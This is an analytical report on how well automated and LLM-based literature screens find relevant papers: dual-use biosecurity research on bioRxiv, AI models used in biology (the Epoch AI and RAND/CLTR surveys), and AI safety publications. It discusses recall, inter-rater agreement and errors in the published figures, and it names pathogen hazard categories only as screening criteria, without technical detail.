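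The model scored every paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and the team flagged a paper if its average on any criterion was at least 3, which means "moderate" evidence. The model could count direct evidence, such as a reported result, and what the team calls contextual evidence, where the design of an experiment implies a concern that the abstract never mentions. Including contextual evidence is a sensible way to catch papers that don't discuss their own risks.

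Of the 232 flagged papers, 114 reached the threshold on a DURC criterion, 142 on a pandemic criterion and 53 on a governance criterion. Some reached it on more than one kind of criterion, and 13 on all three. Just over half of the flagged papers (118) didn't reach it on any DURC criterion.

A paper is flagged if it meets any one criterion, and one of the pandemic criteria covers any research involving a pathogen that could plausibly cause a pandemic. A vaccine study could therefore be flagged even if it didn't enhance a pathogen. Sharma and colleagues describe the flagged papers as containing "dual-use-adjacent" knowledge and don't claim that they are dangerous, so the 23.2% is not an estimate of the share of papers that are hazardous.

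### How steady the scores are

The team calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each criterion to measure how consistently GPT-4.1 scored the same papers across three runs. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and Krippendorff recommends at least 0.80 for reliable conclusions and at least 0.67 for tentative ones. GPT-4.1's values ranged from 0.33 to 0.797, so none met the stricter standard.

The results for the nine DURC criteria are hard to read because Sharma and colleagues define the criteria under one set of names and report alpha under another.

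| Code | Name in the definitions and prompt | Name in the alpha results | Alpha, GPT-4.1 | Alpha, GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Enhanced virulence | Enhanced harm potential | 0.797 | 0.519 |
| D2 | Disrupted countermeasures | Disruption of immunity | 0.644 | 0.693 |
| D3 | Treatment resistance | Antimicrobial resistance | 0.664 | 0.827 |
| D4 | Altered host range | Enhanced transmissibility | 0.752 | 0.773 |
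| D5 | Aerosol transmission | Enhanced virulence | 0.613 | 0.619 |
| D6 | Altered tissue tropism | Immune evasion | 0.758 | 0.657 |
| D7 | Environmental persistence | Novel platform | 0.721 | 0.544 |
| D8 | Weaponisation | Scaled production | 0.531 | 0.248 |
| D9 | Novel properties | Weaponization | 0.668 | 0.659 |

The two names mean roughly the same thing for D1 to D3, but mostly differ in meaning from D4 onwards. "Enhanced virulence" is D1 in one set and D5 in the other, and weaponisation moves from D8 to D9. The names in the prompt are probably right, since the model scored the papers under those definitions. If so, the 0.758 for "immune evasion" applies to tissue tropism, meaning which tissues a pathogen infects. Sharma and colleagues also miscounted when they reported that GPT-OSS, a second model they tried, reached 0.67 on ten of the 17 criteria. By their own figures, it did so on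 five.

On the pandemic criteria, GPT-4.1's alpha was 0.784 for the type of pathogen, 0.711 for enhancement and 0.553 for transmission. Alpha was generally lower on the governance criteria. Four of the five were below 0.6, including 0.395 for details relevant to weaponisation and 0.332 for ways of making or acquiring an agent. The model's ratings of these details were often inconsistent, though they are among those a biosecurity reviewer would most want to catch.

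Unsteady scores matter most near the threshold. A paper that scores 3, 3 and 2 on a criterion averages 2.67 and gets no flag, even though two of the three runs put it at the threshold. Flagging a paper if any run reached 3 would miss fewer relevant papers but produce more false alarms. For a different task, *Identifying Evidence-Based Nudges in Biomedical Literature with Large Language Models* (2026) compared a single pass of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, with a majority vote over seven more random runs. The single pass found 72% of the relevant papers. The vote found only 12%, but every paper it selected was relevant.

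The results may depend more on which model scores the papers than on which run is used. Across the 17 criteria, GPT-4.1 gave the filtered bioRxiv papers an average score of 1.16, while GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from the same company, gave them an average of 0.19. With the threshold fixed at 3, the two models would presumably flag very different numbers of papers, but Sharma and colleagues give a flag count only for GPT-4.1.

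GPT-4.1's average of 1.16 looks doubtful, however. In the team's plot of its scores, most are zero and few reach 1, which would put the average well below 1. The team instructed the model to list only the criteria on which a paper scored at least 1, so they may have left out the zeros when averaging. If so, the real gap between the models is smaller than the published one.

### Would experts agree with the flags?

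Consistent scores can still be wrong. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the screen lacks large-scale human validation, and they plan to compare its scores with expert labels. Its precision and recall will be unknown until that comparison is done.

Models can match experts' hazard ratings under the right conditions. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of risky science questions, used a committee of three leading models to rate severity on a five-level scale. The committee gave the same rating as experts 91% of the time and was never off by more than one level. But the ratings followed a detailed scheme that combined how strictly regulators control the material with what the person asking wanted to do. A question with a defensive purpose got the lowest rating, however strictly controlled the material was. That rule would work poorly for research papers, because nearly all of them have a defensive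 or medical purpose.

Experts also disagree about papers more than the 91% might suggest. For *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) asked three specialists, each with at least 15 years of experience, whether 22 virus studies met the US criteria for dangerous gain-of-function research. The specialists agreed that nine did and six did not, and split on the other seven. One study appears twice in the published table, once as a unanimous yes and once as a split decision. The most experienced specialist wrote an assessment first and the others said whether they agreed, which probably made them agree more often than if they had worked independently.

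Recall for these 22 papers depends heavily on how split votes are counted. A screen that flagged only the nine papers unanimously voted dangerous would have a recall of 100% if a paper needs all three votes to count as dangerous, 69% if it needs two, and 56% if it needs one.

### Papers that don't use the expected words

Godbold and colleagues also provide the best evidence on how keywords fail in this field. They collected 20,099 PubMed papers with the phrase "gain of function" in the title or abstract. In almost three-quarters of them, the phrase referred to mutations in human genes, as in cancer research, and the abstract mentioned no microbe. After sorting the rest by software and by hand, the team found 15 papers that reported dangerous gain-of-function experiments, fewer than one in 1,000 of the papers collected.

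Searching for "gain of function" would also miss most of the relevant work. The team has been collecting papers on harmful gene sequences since 2005, to help companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. In 62 of those papers, researchers had moved a sequence into a different microbe and shown that the microbe gained an ability involved in causing disease. By the team's account, most of the 62 meet the US criteria. Only 12 had "gain of function" in the title or abstract, so a search for the phrase would have missed the other 50, or 81%. Researchers who do these experiments don't usually call them that, so leaving the phrase out doesn't necessarily mean they were hiding anything.

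Searching for names, as the bioRxiv filter does, avoids that problem, because an abstract about a dangerous virus will normally name the virus. But a list of names can also miss papers. None of the bacteria and viruses in the 15 dangerous papers was a select agent, the US term for the organisms and toxins under the tightest legal control. The bioRxiv list extends well beyond select agents, so it would not necessarily miss the same papers, but it can only find names that somebody thought to include. Authors may also use an abbreviation or an older name, or discuss a protein without naming the organism it comes from.

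Work done with AI is a growing problem for such lists. Sharma and colleagues note that AI models can produce new proteins and genetic sequences that fall outside rules based on known pathogens. A paper about a newly designed protein might not contain any listed name, because the protein has no natural source.

Sharma and colleagues call their filter "high-recall", but they accept that it must miss relevant papers that use different words, and they haven't measured how many.

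### How many papers the filter could have missed

The filter dropped 50,352 bioRxiv preprints. A language model scored a random 500 of them and a random 500 papers from arXiv, which mostly hosts physics, mathematics and computer science. The average score across all 17 criteria was 0.020 for the dropped bioRxiv papers and 0.001 for the arXiv papers.

The team used these samples as negative controls. Since the dropped papers contained none of the listed names, the team expected nothing worth flagging in them and took the low scores as a sign that the system worked. This assumes that the keyword filter was right, which a search for missed papers has to test. The team also showed that the scores differed significantly from random numbers between 0 and 5, but a model that gave every paper a zero would pass that test too.

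An average can also hide flagged papers. A paper that scores 3 on one criterion and 0 on the other 16 would be flagged, but its average is only 3/17, or about 0.18. An average of 0.020 over 500 papers could therefore include up to about 56 flagged papers, if all the others scored zero. The real number is probably far lower, and could be zero. Sharma and colleagues could settle this by publishing how many of the 500 papers reached the threshold.

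Even if experts had read all 500 papers and found none that deserved a flag, some of the dropped papers could still deserve one. By the rule of three, the share could be up to 0.6% at 95% confidence, or about 300 of the 50,352.

To see what 300 misses would do to recall, assume that GPT-4.1 would have flagged 23.2% of all 2,361 papers that passed the filter, as it did for the 1,000 most recent. That makes 548 flags. If every flag was right and the model missed nothing that it read, then:

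recall = 548 / (548 + 302) = 64%

The assumptions are generous. The next table keeps the 302 misses and varies the share of flags that experts would uphold.

| Flags that experts would uphold | Papers correctly flagged | Recall with 302 misses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 548 | 64% |
| 50% | 274 | 48% |
| 10% | 55 | 15% |

GPT-4.1's own misses would lower recall further. If all its flags were correct but it missed a fifth of the papers it should have flagged, recall would be about 56%.

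These are worst cases, and the filter may have missed almost nothing. But they depend on experts reading the 500 papers and finding nothing. Language models scored the papers and no expert read them, so the evidence doesn't establish a limit of 300 misses or a minimum recall of 64%.

A proper check would be feasible. To show that the filter missed at most a tenth of the papers that deserve a flag, still assuming 548 correct flags, experts would have to read about 2,500 dropped papers and find none that deserve one. At five minutes each, that would take about 200 hours. If they did find some, they could instead estimate how many the filter missed.

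*Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026) included such a check, though on a harmless subject. A language model sorted papers about agent-based modelling, a type of computer simulation, into biology and other fields. The three authors then labelled 150 papers from each group without knowing what the model had decided. They found that 16 of the 150 papers the model had rejected as non-biology were about biology, and estimated that about 1,700 of its 15,651 rejections were wrong. Judging whether a paper is hazardous takes longer than judging whether it is about biology, but the same design would work. Mixing flagged and unflagged papers is important because a reader who knows that a screen has cleared a paper may look at it less carefully.

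### What titles and abstracts leave out

Both the Sandia classifiers and the bioRxiv screen used only titles and abstracts, which are free and easy to collect in bulk. An abstract usually names the organism and the main result but rarely includes the quantities, conditions and steps needed to repeat an experiment. Sharma and colleagues point out that those details are in the methods section, the supplementary files or the code.

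This problem is especially serious for their governance criteria, which cover that kind of detail. Only 53 of the 1,000 papers reached the threshold on one of them. This may be because few of the papers give away practical details, or because few authors put such details in their abstracts. The screen can't distinguish between the two, so a low governance score doesn't show that the full paper is safe to publish.

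Abstracts also leave out facts that would clear a paper. In the review of 22 virus studies, the specialists cleared one because the researchers had tested a viral protein without live virus. They cleared another partly because a figure showed that the mutation under study didn't help the virus to replicate. A screen limited to abstracts could easily have flagged both.

*Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining*, a 2026 medical genetics study, gives a rough measure of this loss. It had models look for papers that report laboratory tests of specific gene variants. From abstracts alone, the models found 88.5% to 90.4% of these papers. Abstracts often omit whether anyone tested the variant directly, which could explain the remaining errors. A screen for hazards could miss more papers, because authors have less reason to mention a hazard than a test.

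Giving the model the full paper, the obvious remedy, can lower recall. In the test of Llama 3.1 8B, recall fell from 72% with the title, abstract and introduction to 51% with the full text, possibly because the extra material distracted the model. A current model would probably handle a long paper much better, but a developer would have to test that before relying on it. Alternatively, the model could read the methods section separately and answer the same questions about it.

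Sharma and colleagues do have one encouraging example. They ran their screen on a bat coronavirus study with a legitimate public-health aim, and it averaged above 3 on three criteria. The stated aim didn't stop the model from detecting the technical content. But this is a single paper, chosen by the team, and its abstract described the relevant experiments. A vaguer abstract about the same work would have given the model much less information, and the paper reached the model only because it named a listed virus.

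## Searching the literature for AI models in biology

Analysts also search papers for AI tools that could matter for biological risk, such as models that design proteins or predict how a virus will mutate. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends that governments do this regularly and use published evidence of dangerous capabilities to decide which tools to test. Of the kinds of search with published numbers, this is the closest to triage of dual-use AI research. But the two main surveys look for AI tools in biology in general, so a miss is any tool they should have listed but didn't, even a harmless one.

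### Epoch AI's survey

In April 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, published *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey commissioned by the funder Sentinel Bio. It covers models released since September 2024 in nine categories, from protein engineering to AI agents that do biology research. The team wanted complete coverage of notable models and broad coverage of the rest. It added the notable models it knew of by hand and relied on an automated pipeline for the others:

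1. The team searched Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large indexes of research papers, and ChemRxiv, a preprint server for chemistry. It used keywords and, on OpenAlex, also concepts, which are topic labels attached to papers.
2. GPT-5-mini read each title and abstract and answered "yes", "no" or "maybe". The team kept the maybes, because missing a relevant paper would cost more than screening another full text.
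3. A language model screened the full text of the remaining papers with a similar prompt.
4. Gemini 3.0 Flash picked out every AI model described in each paper and recorded its name, category, training data, safeguards and availability, with quotations to support each entry.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate papers from the search | about 34,000 |
| Papers kept by the abstract screen | not published |
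| Papers the team couldn't retrieve automatically | 643 |
| Of these, downloaded by hand | 478 |
| Of these, dropped because of the cost of buying them | 165 |
| Papers kept by the full-text screen | not published |
| AI models in the final database | 1,196 |

Without the two missing counts, outsiders can't tell how strict each screen was. The final figure counts models, and one paper can describe several, so at most about 3.5% of the candidate papers supplied a model. If 1% of the roughly 33,000 rejected papers were relevant, the screens missed about 330 relevant papers.

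The only loss Epoch AI quantifies is the 165 papers that passed the abstract screen but that it did not buy. If each described one eligible model, their absence alone would leave the database missing 12% of the models it should contain. The real loss is probably smaller, because the full-text screen would have rejected some of these papers. The loss is greatest in fields where people rarely post free copies of their papers.

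### Gaps in the search terms

Each Semantic Scholar query combines topic phrases with method phrases. The protein engineering query, for example, matches only papers that contain a phrase like "protein design" or "protein folding" and another like "machine learning" or "neural network".

The survey's definitions include designing antibodies, designing guides for CRISPR gene editing, and predicting drug resistance in pathogens, but none of the published queries has a phrase for any of these. The survey could still have found papers on these subjects if they used another listed phrase, or through the OpenAlex and ChemRxiv searches, whose queries Epoch AI didn't publish.

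The method phrases can also miss relevant papers. DNABERT is a 2021 model trained on DNA sequences, and Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* reproduces its abstract as an example. The abstract includes the phrase "pre-trained bidirectional encoder representation" but doesn't mention machine learning, deep learning or neural networks, and it contains none of the topic phrases. DNABERT is too old for the new survey, but if these queries ran on titles and abstracts, they would miss a new paper written in the same way. The OpenAlex concept search is a sensible precaution because it depends less on exact wording, though how many papers it added is unknown.

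In the extraction prompt, the team called pathogen prediction a high-priority category and told Gemini not to miss any models in it. This instruction applied only to papers that the search had found and both screens had kept.

### What Epoch AI checked

Epoch AI does not report recall for any stage or a comparison of either screen with human labels. Its manual checks came at the end, when a researcher verified every field for 72 notable models and the team checked every entry that listed a safeguard, such as removing dangerous viruses from the training data.

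The second check can catch safeguards that Gemini recorded by mistake, but it can't find safeguards that Gemini overlooked in the other entries. The true share of models with documented safeguards could therefore be somewhat higher than the reported 3.2%.

That percentage also depends heavily on which models are in the database. The published figures imply that 38 models have safeguards: 21 of the 22 frontier language models (the most capable general-purpose ones) and 17 of the other 1,174 models. Excluding the 22 language models lowers the share from 3.2% to 1.4%. In 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov reported in *Announcing Expanded Biology AI Coverage* that less than 3% of a smaller set of more than 360 models, selected with a preference for frontier models, had safeguards. The two results look consistent but describe quite different mixtures of models.

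In June 2025, the Epoch AI documentation listed 368 models from all years and said that some important ones were probably missing. The automated search then helped to find more than three times as many from a period of about a year and a half. New categories and growth in the field explain part of the increase, but the older list, built mainly from a literature review, probably lacked many models.

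### The RAND Europe and CLTR index

Epoch AI adapted its categories from the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, a 2025 project by the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank. The two organisations also supplied Epoch AI's first keywords. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) gives the numbers for the index.

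| Stage | Tools |
|---|---|
| From a literature search | 890 |
| From experts | 196 |
| From a targeted search | 45 |
| Total | 1,131 |
| Shortlisted for potential frontier capabilities | 367 |
| Assessed | 57 |

A review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), puts the total at 1,107. The difference is small and may come from duplicates.

The index team rated the 57 tools on their misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability, then combined the ratings into one score. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 tools as "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 as "Amber", meaning they warrant case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. One of the capabilities behind the Red ratings was predicting mutations that could help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity.

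The team chose the 57 tools to cover a variety of tasks, designs and misuse-relevant capabilities, so the 23% rated Red is not an estimate for biological tools in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) nevertheless describes it as 23% of "the highest-performing tools", and adds that 61.5% of the Red tools (eight of 13) were fully open source. The other 310 shortlisted tools got no rating, which is not evidence that they are safe.

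The index gives a rough idea of how much a literature search misses. Experts and the targeted search supplied 241 of the 1,131 tools. If the team credited a tool to the literature search whenever that search had found it, the literature search found 79% of the combined list. Its true recall would be lower, because the three methods together must have missed some tools. Epoch AI changed the keywords to improve recall and searched more recent papers, so the recall of its search could be quite different.

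### Tools that a search of papers can't find

Some tools are never described in a paper. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited insight into models that biotech and pharmaceutical companies build for their own use. Literature searches probably also miss small adaptations of public models. Epoch AI's database includes 253 fine-tuned versions of existing models, 58 of them based on ESM-2, a protein language model. Anyone with a suitable dataset can make another and put it online without writing a paper. This is probably getting more common. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), which draws on interviews with experts, reports that AI coding agents have made existing biological tools more accessible and can help to create new ones.

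RAND plans to address part of this problem with a successor to the index, which would search the web automatically for new tools. To triage them by hazard, it would use a specialised language model to read their technical descriptions and make a first assessment of risk, then send the priority cases to experts. It could find tools that have a code repository but no paper, though not tools that people keep private.

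Other models have papers that don't present them as biological. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, its first survey of the field, gives the example of Galactica, a language model trained mostly on text but also on large protein and gene databases. The 2026 survey's category for general-purpose models makes up about 13% of its database, but none of the published queries is for that category. Adding well-known language models by hand fills the most obvious gap, but a lesser-known model with some biological training data could easily go unnoticed.

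US regulation had a similar gap. An October 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but lowered the threshold to 10²³ for models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data. The first Epoch AI survey estimated that all known protein sequences would total about 1.4 trillion tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Leading language models were training on around 10 trillion. A developer could therefore have included every known protein sequence without triggering the lower threshold, because the training data would not have been primarily biological. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

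A search by model name can also miss a paper that is in the database. If a paper calls its model only "our method", the extraction prompt requires Gemini to record "[Unnamed model]". The authors may name the tool later, when they release the code, and an analyst who searches the database for that name will not find the paper.

A tool can also be missing from a list for reasons unrelated to the search. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026) used the new database to study protein engineering in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a weekend hackathon project. They noticed that the influential tool ProteinMPNN was missing and that the ESM models were not in the protein engineering category. Neither case is evidence of poor recall, because ProteinMPNN came out in 2022, before the period the survey covers, and the ESM models were filed under "general purpose".

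### Testing the search with a list of known models

Anyone with access to the pipeline's records could estimate its recall by checking whether it found the models on a list compiled by another method. The tester would first remove models that fall outside the survey's dates and categories, then search for the rest by paper title, because model names are unreliable. Entries the team added by hand must not count as found. A column in the database records whether a person or the pipeline added each paper.

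In an invented example, the list contains 80 eligible models, each with its own paper.

| Stage | Known papers remaining | Share kept at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Returned by the search | 70 of 80 | 88% |
| Kept by the abstract screen | 67 | 96% |
| Full text obtained | 65 | 97% |
| Kept by the full-text screen | 64 | 98% |

Recall is 64/80, or 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 87%. Most of the missed papers are lost in the search, so replacing GPT-5-mini with a better model would hardly help. Leaving the search out of the test would raise measured recall to 64/70, or 91%.

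The same test gives an estimate of how many models exist. If the pipeline found n₁ models, the independent list has n₂ and m are on both, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Biologists use this formula to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If the pipeline had found 1,000 models, the estimated total would be 1,000 × 80/64 = 1,250, so it would have missed about 250. The estimate is reliable only if models on the independent list are no easier to find than the others. Famous models are usually easier to find, so a list of famous models would make recall look too high and the number of misses too low.

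Several lists could be used for this test. For its first survey, Epoch AI gathered models from benchmark leaderboards, review articles and popular downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A tester could check the same sources for models released since September 2024. The *Biosecurity Statements Repository* is another option, but its tool categories are partly adapted from the RAND Europe and CLTR index, so it may miss some of the same tools. The tools that experts suggested for the index would be especially useful, because the experts didn't have to rely on keywords. The index doesn't disclose even the 57 tools it assessed, which Manlangit and colleagues interpret as a precaution against misuse, so RAND Europe and CLTR might have to run this test privately.

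Epoch AI could first check how many of the notable models it added by hand also appeared in its search results. This would take little work, but notable models are the ones a search is most likely to find. A random sample of recent biology models from Hugging Face would be a harder test. Some of those models would have no paper, so no search of papers could find them. The tester should report recall both with and without them, to separate these misses from the ones that better keywords could fix.

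## Counting AI safety papers

Researchers also search the literature for papers on AI safety, to see how fast the field is growing and which problems get little attention. The figures in this section measure how well a screen finds safety-relevant papers, not hazardous ones. The two categories overlap most in papers that test AI models for dangerous capabilities or deal with biological risk, and the screens have found very few of those.

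### Early classifiers

*RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of 11 text-sorting tasks from real work, included one on AI safety. Models had to pick out research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They got written instructions and 50 labelled examples, then sorted 1,639 papers and blog posts.

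Under the definition, a paper counted only if concern about transformative AI had motivated it, whether or not the authors mentioned that concern. A paper they would probably have written anyway did not count. This rule excluded most research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model. The judgment is "inherently subjective", according to the instructions, and an abstract often contains little evidence of motive.

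Alex and colleagues scored the results by averaging the F1 scores of the two classes. GPT-3 got 0.656 with examples and 0.362 without them, while crowd workers got 0.609. Always guessing the more common class scored 0.344, which implies that this class made up only about 52% of the test set and that safety research was far more common there than in any real archive. Crowd workers were much better at recognising stated harms than at judging what counts as safety research. On another task in the benchmark, they scored 0.857 at telling whether a paper's impact statement mentioned a harmful application.

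A year later, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, built a classifier to find papers they had missed. Their collection included 707 arXiv papers on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. The number of these papers fell sharply after 2019, while posts on a specialist forum kept increasing, so the team suspected a gap in the collection.

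Kirchner and colleagues trained a logistic regression to separate the 707 alignment papers in their collection from 1,679 others cited by those papers. It gave a random alignment paper a higher score than a random cited paper about 75% of the time (an AUC of 0.75). They then ran it on arXiv's AI section and added the 4,621 papers that scored above 75%, more than six times the original number. They published no precision or recall for that cut-off. Cited alignment papers that were missing from the collection counted as negative examples in training, so the classifier could have learned to reject some of the papers it was meant to find.

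### Georgetown's classifier

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) publishes statistics on AI safety research, using a corpus of more than 280 million scholarly articles. ETO found no accepted definition of the field, so it wrote its own. The definition covers research focused on making AI systems do their intended job in real use with minimal harmful side effects. It is deliberately broad and includes robustness, explainability, unwanted bias and alignment with human values. It usually leaves out privacy research, research agendas and arguments about what fairness means.

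ETO's *Documentation* describes how the team turned this definition into a classifier:

1. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one as safety research or not.
2. The team wrote 83 rules for guessing the label. Most looked for keywords, text patterns or publication dates, and 14 used clusters of similar articles. ETO kept only rules with a precision of at least 74% on a development set.
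3. The rules together produced rough labels for the training articles, most of which nobody had labelled by hand.
4. A logistic regression learned from the rough labels.

The classifier has a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%, so it misses about one in five of the articles that staff labelled as safety research. Schuerger and colleagues, also at Georgetown, built their gain-of-function network in much the same way, and its recall is similar.

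The published scores also imply that about 31% of the labelled test articles were relevant. If the test set contained 15% of the labelled articles, as planned, it had about 420 articles, about 130 of them relevant. The 95% confidence interval for recall would then be roughly 72% to 86%.

The 74% threshold for rules favours precision. The team would have dropped a rule that was right 60% of the time, even if it caught oddly worded papers that the other rules missed. Dropping such rules may not have caused the screen to miss many papers, since an average of five rules applied to each development article.

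Other researchers relabelled 256 of the articles and agreed with the first label on only 75%, so the decimal places overstate how certain the labels are. The recall figure also covers just one stage, because an article must first pass ETO's separate classifier for AI research. In the corpus as a whole, 51% of articles have no abstract, so the classifiers must classify them from little more than a title.

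Recall isn't always higher for other subjects. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) reports a recall of 75% for the same centre's cybersecurity classifier and 73% for a model prompted to find research on chip design. A similar prompt for papers on developing large language models reached 100%, perhaps because such papers nearly always name the technology.

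### Two counts from 2026

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, covers every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2019 to 2026, except for NeurIPS 2026. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted the papers into four classes by title and abstract: safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It labelled 2,328 of the 55,794 papers (4.2%) as safety. The post gives no accuracy figures, but its authors published the prompts and the model's reasoning for every paper, so outsiders could check the labels.

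Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, screened 69,290 papers from ten venues between 2020 and 2025. Besides the same three conferences, they included a general AI conference, three on language processing and three on AI ethics. They used two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in two stages:

- The first stage assigned each paper to one of four classes from its title and abstract. It kept 8,374 papers, of which it classed 3,172 as safety and 5,202 as ethics.
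- The second stage read the same text with a much longer prompt and scored how central the concern was to the paper. It removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a side note.

This left 2,182 confirmed safety papers, 3.1% of the total. The second stage could flag a misclassified paper but not reclassify it, so any safety paper that the first stage had labelled as ethics kept that label.

The difference between 4.2% and 3.1% is mostly due to the years covered. Only the three-conference count includes papers from 2026, 8.3% of which were safety papers. For 2020 to 2025, the share in that count was 3.2% (1,320 of 41,114 papers).

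| Year | Three-conference count | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 6.4% |

The match is only weak evidence that either count is right. Both projects used DeepSeek models and four classes with nearly the same names. All 17 safety subdomains in the three-conference count are among the 19 that Silva and Oduro use, so the two schemes probably have a common source. If one count leaves out a type of paper, the other is likely to miss it too.

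### What happens to unclear papers

ETO told its labellers to assume that an article does not qualify if its argument, subject or relevance to AI is unclear. Silva and Oduro, by contrast, told their first-stage model to keep a paper and record low confidence when it was unclear whether the paper belonged in safety or ethics.

Suppose 400 of 10,000 papers are about safety. The screener correctly classifies 300 of these and 9,300 of the others with high confidence. The remaining 400 papers are unclear, and 100 of them are about safety.

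| Rule for unclear papers | Papers counted | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | 300 | 75% | 100% |
| Keep | 700 | 100% | 57% |

The true number is 400, so excluding the unclear papers makes the count too low and including them makes it too high. The two counts differ by more than a factor of two, although the screener has the same information in both cases.

Silva and Oduro kept unclear papers because a second stage can remove papers that were kept by mistake but can't restore papers that were excluded. Their second stage removed 31% of the papers classed as safety.

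At ETO, the exclude rule applied to the people who made the reference labels. If a labeller rejected an unclear article that was in fact about safety, the article became a negative example. If the classifier also rejected it, that counted as correct, so the measured recall of 79.8% doesn't count such articles as misses.

People who build reading lists have also had to choose a rule for which papers to include. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started from about 350 known papers and collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them. Claude, Anthropic's language model, then read the roughly 3,000 it was confident were about safety. This search doesn't depend on keywords, but it misses papers that cite fewer than three of the starting papers and work that isn't on arXiv. After a commenter suggested two more sources, the author found that the list had nothing from the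 online journal Distill and lacked two papers from a series on the inner workings of language models.

*S2ORC Safety*, a dataset of 16,806 papers posted by a user named matthewkenney, used a language model to screen whole clusters of similar papers and then individual papers. A "rescue" pass relabelled exclusions that looked suspicious. This can recover some papers that an overly strict first pass excluded, but not those whose exclusion didn't look suspicious.

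### How Silva and Oduro checked their labels

Silva and Oduro ran samples of the papers through a second model from another company, Google's Gemma 4 26B, with the same prompts. One author then read the title and abstract of each paper the models disagreed on and chose its label.

| Decision | Agreement between models | Cohen's kappa | Disagreements in which the author sided with the study's model |
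|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop the paper | 98% | 0.89 | 12 of 30 |
| Is the concern central enough? | 85% | 0.46 | 29 of 34 |
| Does the abstract mention social harm? | 85% | 0.70 | 25 of 32 |

The 98% estimate covers all 69,290 papers, most of which are clearly about something else. The other 2% is nearly 1,400 papers, which is many compared with the 8,374 that the first stage kept.

In the 30 disagreements about keeping a paper, the author overruled the study's model 18 times, always to drop a paper that the model had kept. Some of these papers were about bias in the statistical sense. A keep rule should produce this pattern, and the author found no paper that the model had wrongly dropped.

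The kappa of 0.46 measures agreement on how central safety or ethics is to a paper, which Silva and Oduro call their weakest label. About 77% of the kept papers pass this test, so two models that passed papers at random would often agree (about 72% of the time, judging from the published figures). Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by chance agreement of this kind, is 0.79. Still, disagreement on 15% of the kept papers amounts to about 1,250 papers, so a different model could have produced a noticeably different total.

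Nobody read the papers on which the models agreed, so any safety paper that both models dropped was missed. Such papers may be fairly common, since GPT-4o and Claude missed many of the same medical studies in the test by Sanghera and colleagues.

Reading the dropped papers in the sample would have helped only a little. The sample had 100 papers from each of the two rejected classes. By the rule of three, even if none of the 100 papers were misses, up to 3% of the class could be. Across all 60,916 dropped papers, that would be very roughly 1,800 misses, compared with 6,408 confirmed safety and ethics papers. The true number could be much smaller, but the published checks can't rule out that many misses.

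### One set of papers, two definitions

Comparison with an earlier screen shows how much the definition matters. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They began with 102,329 papers from major conferences and kept the 11,831 that matched at least one of 216 safety or ethics keywords. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check whether each paper's main contribution was to safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers.

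Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 75 known safety papers and caught 68 of them, a recall of 91%. On 75 ethics papers, recall was 80%. These figures are probably too high, because the test papers came from the reference lists of the same surveys that had supplied the keywords.

The false-positive rates in that test, 41% for the safety keywords and 56% for the ethics keywords, are hard to explain because only 12% of the whole corpus matched any keyword. Perhaps most of the false positives were ethics papers that matched safety keywords and safety papers that matched ethics keywords. If not, the filter used on the corpus must have been stricter than the one in the test, and it probably missed more papers.

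Two people labelled 120 of Gemini's decisions, whether or not anyone had disputed them, which made the check better designed than one limited to disagreements. One person agreed with Gemini on 109 and the other on 113. But all 120 papers had already passed the keyword filter, so the check doesn't cover papers that lacked the keywords.

Silva and Oduro found 4,317 of these papers in their own results. The table gives the first-stage class each group received.

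| Label from Roytburg and Miller | Papers | Safety | Ethics | Reliability | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 4.7% | 81.1% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 27.3% | 9.6% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 19.2% | 18.3% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

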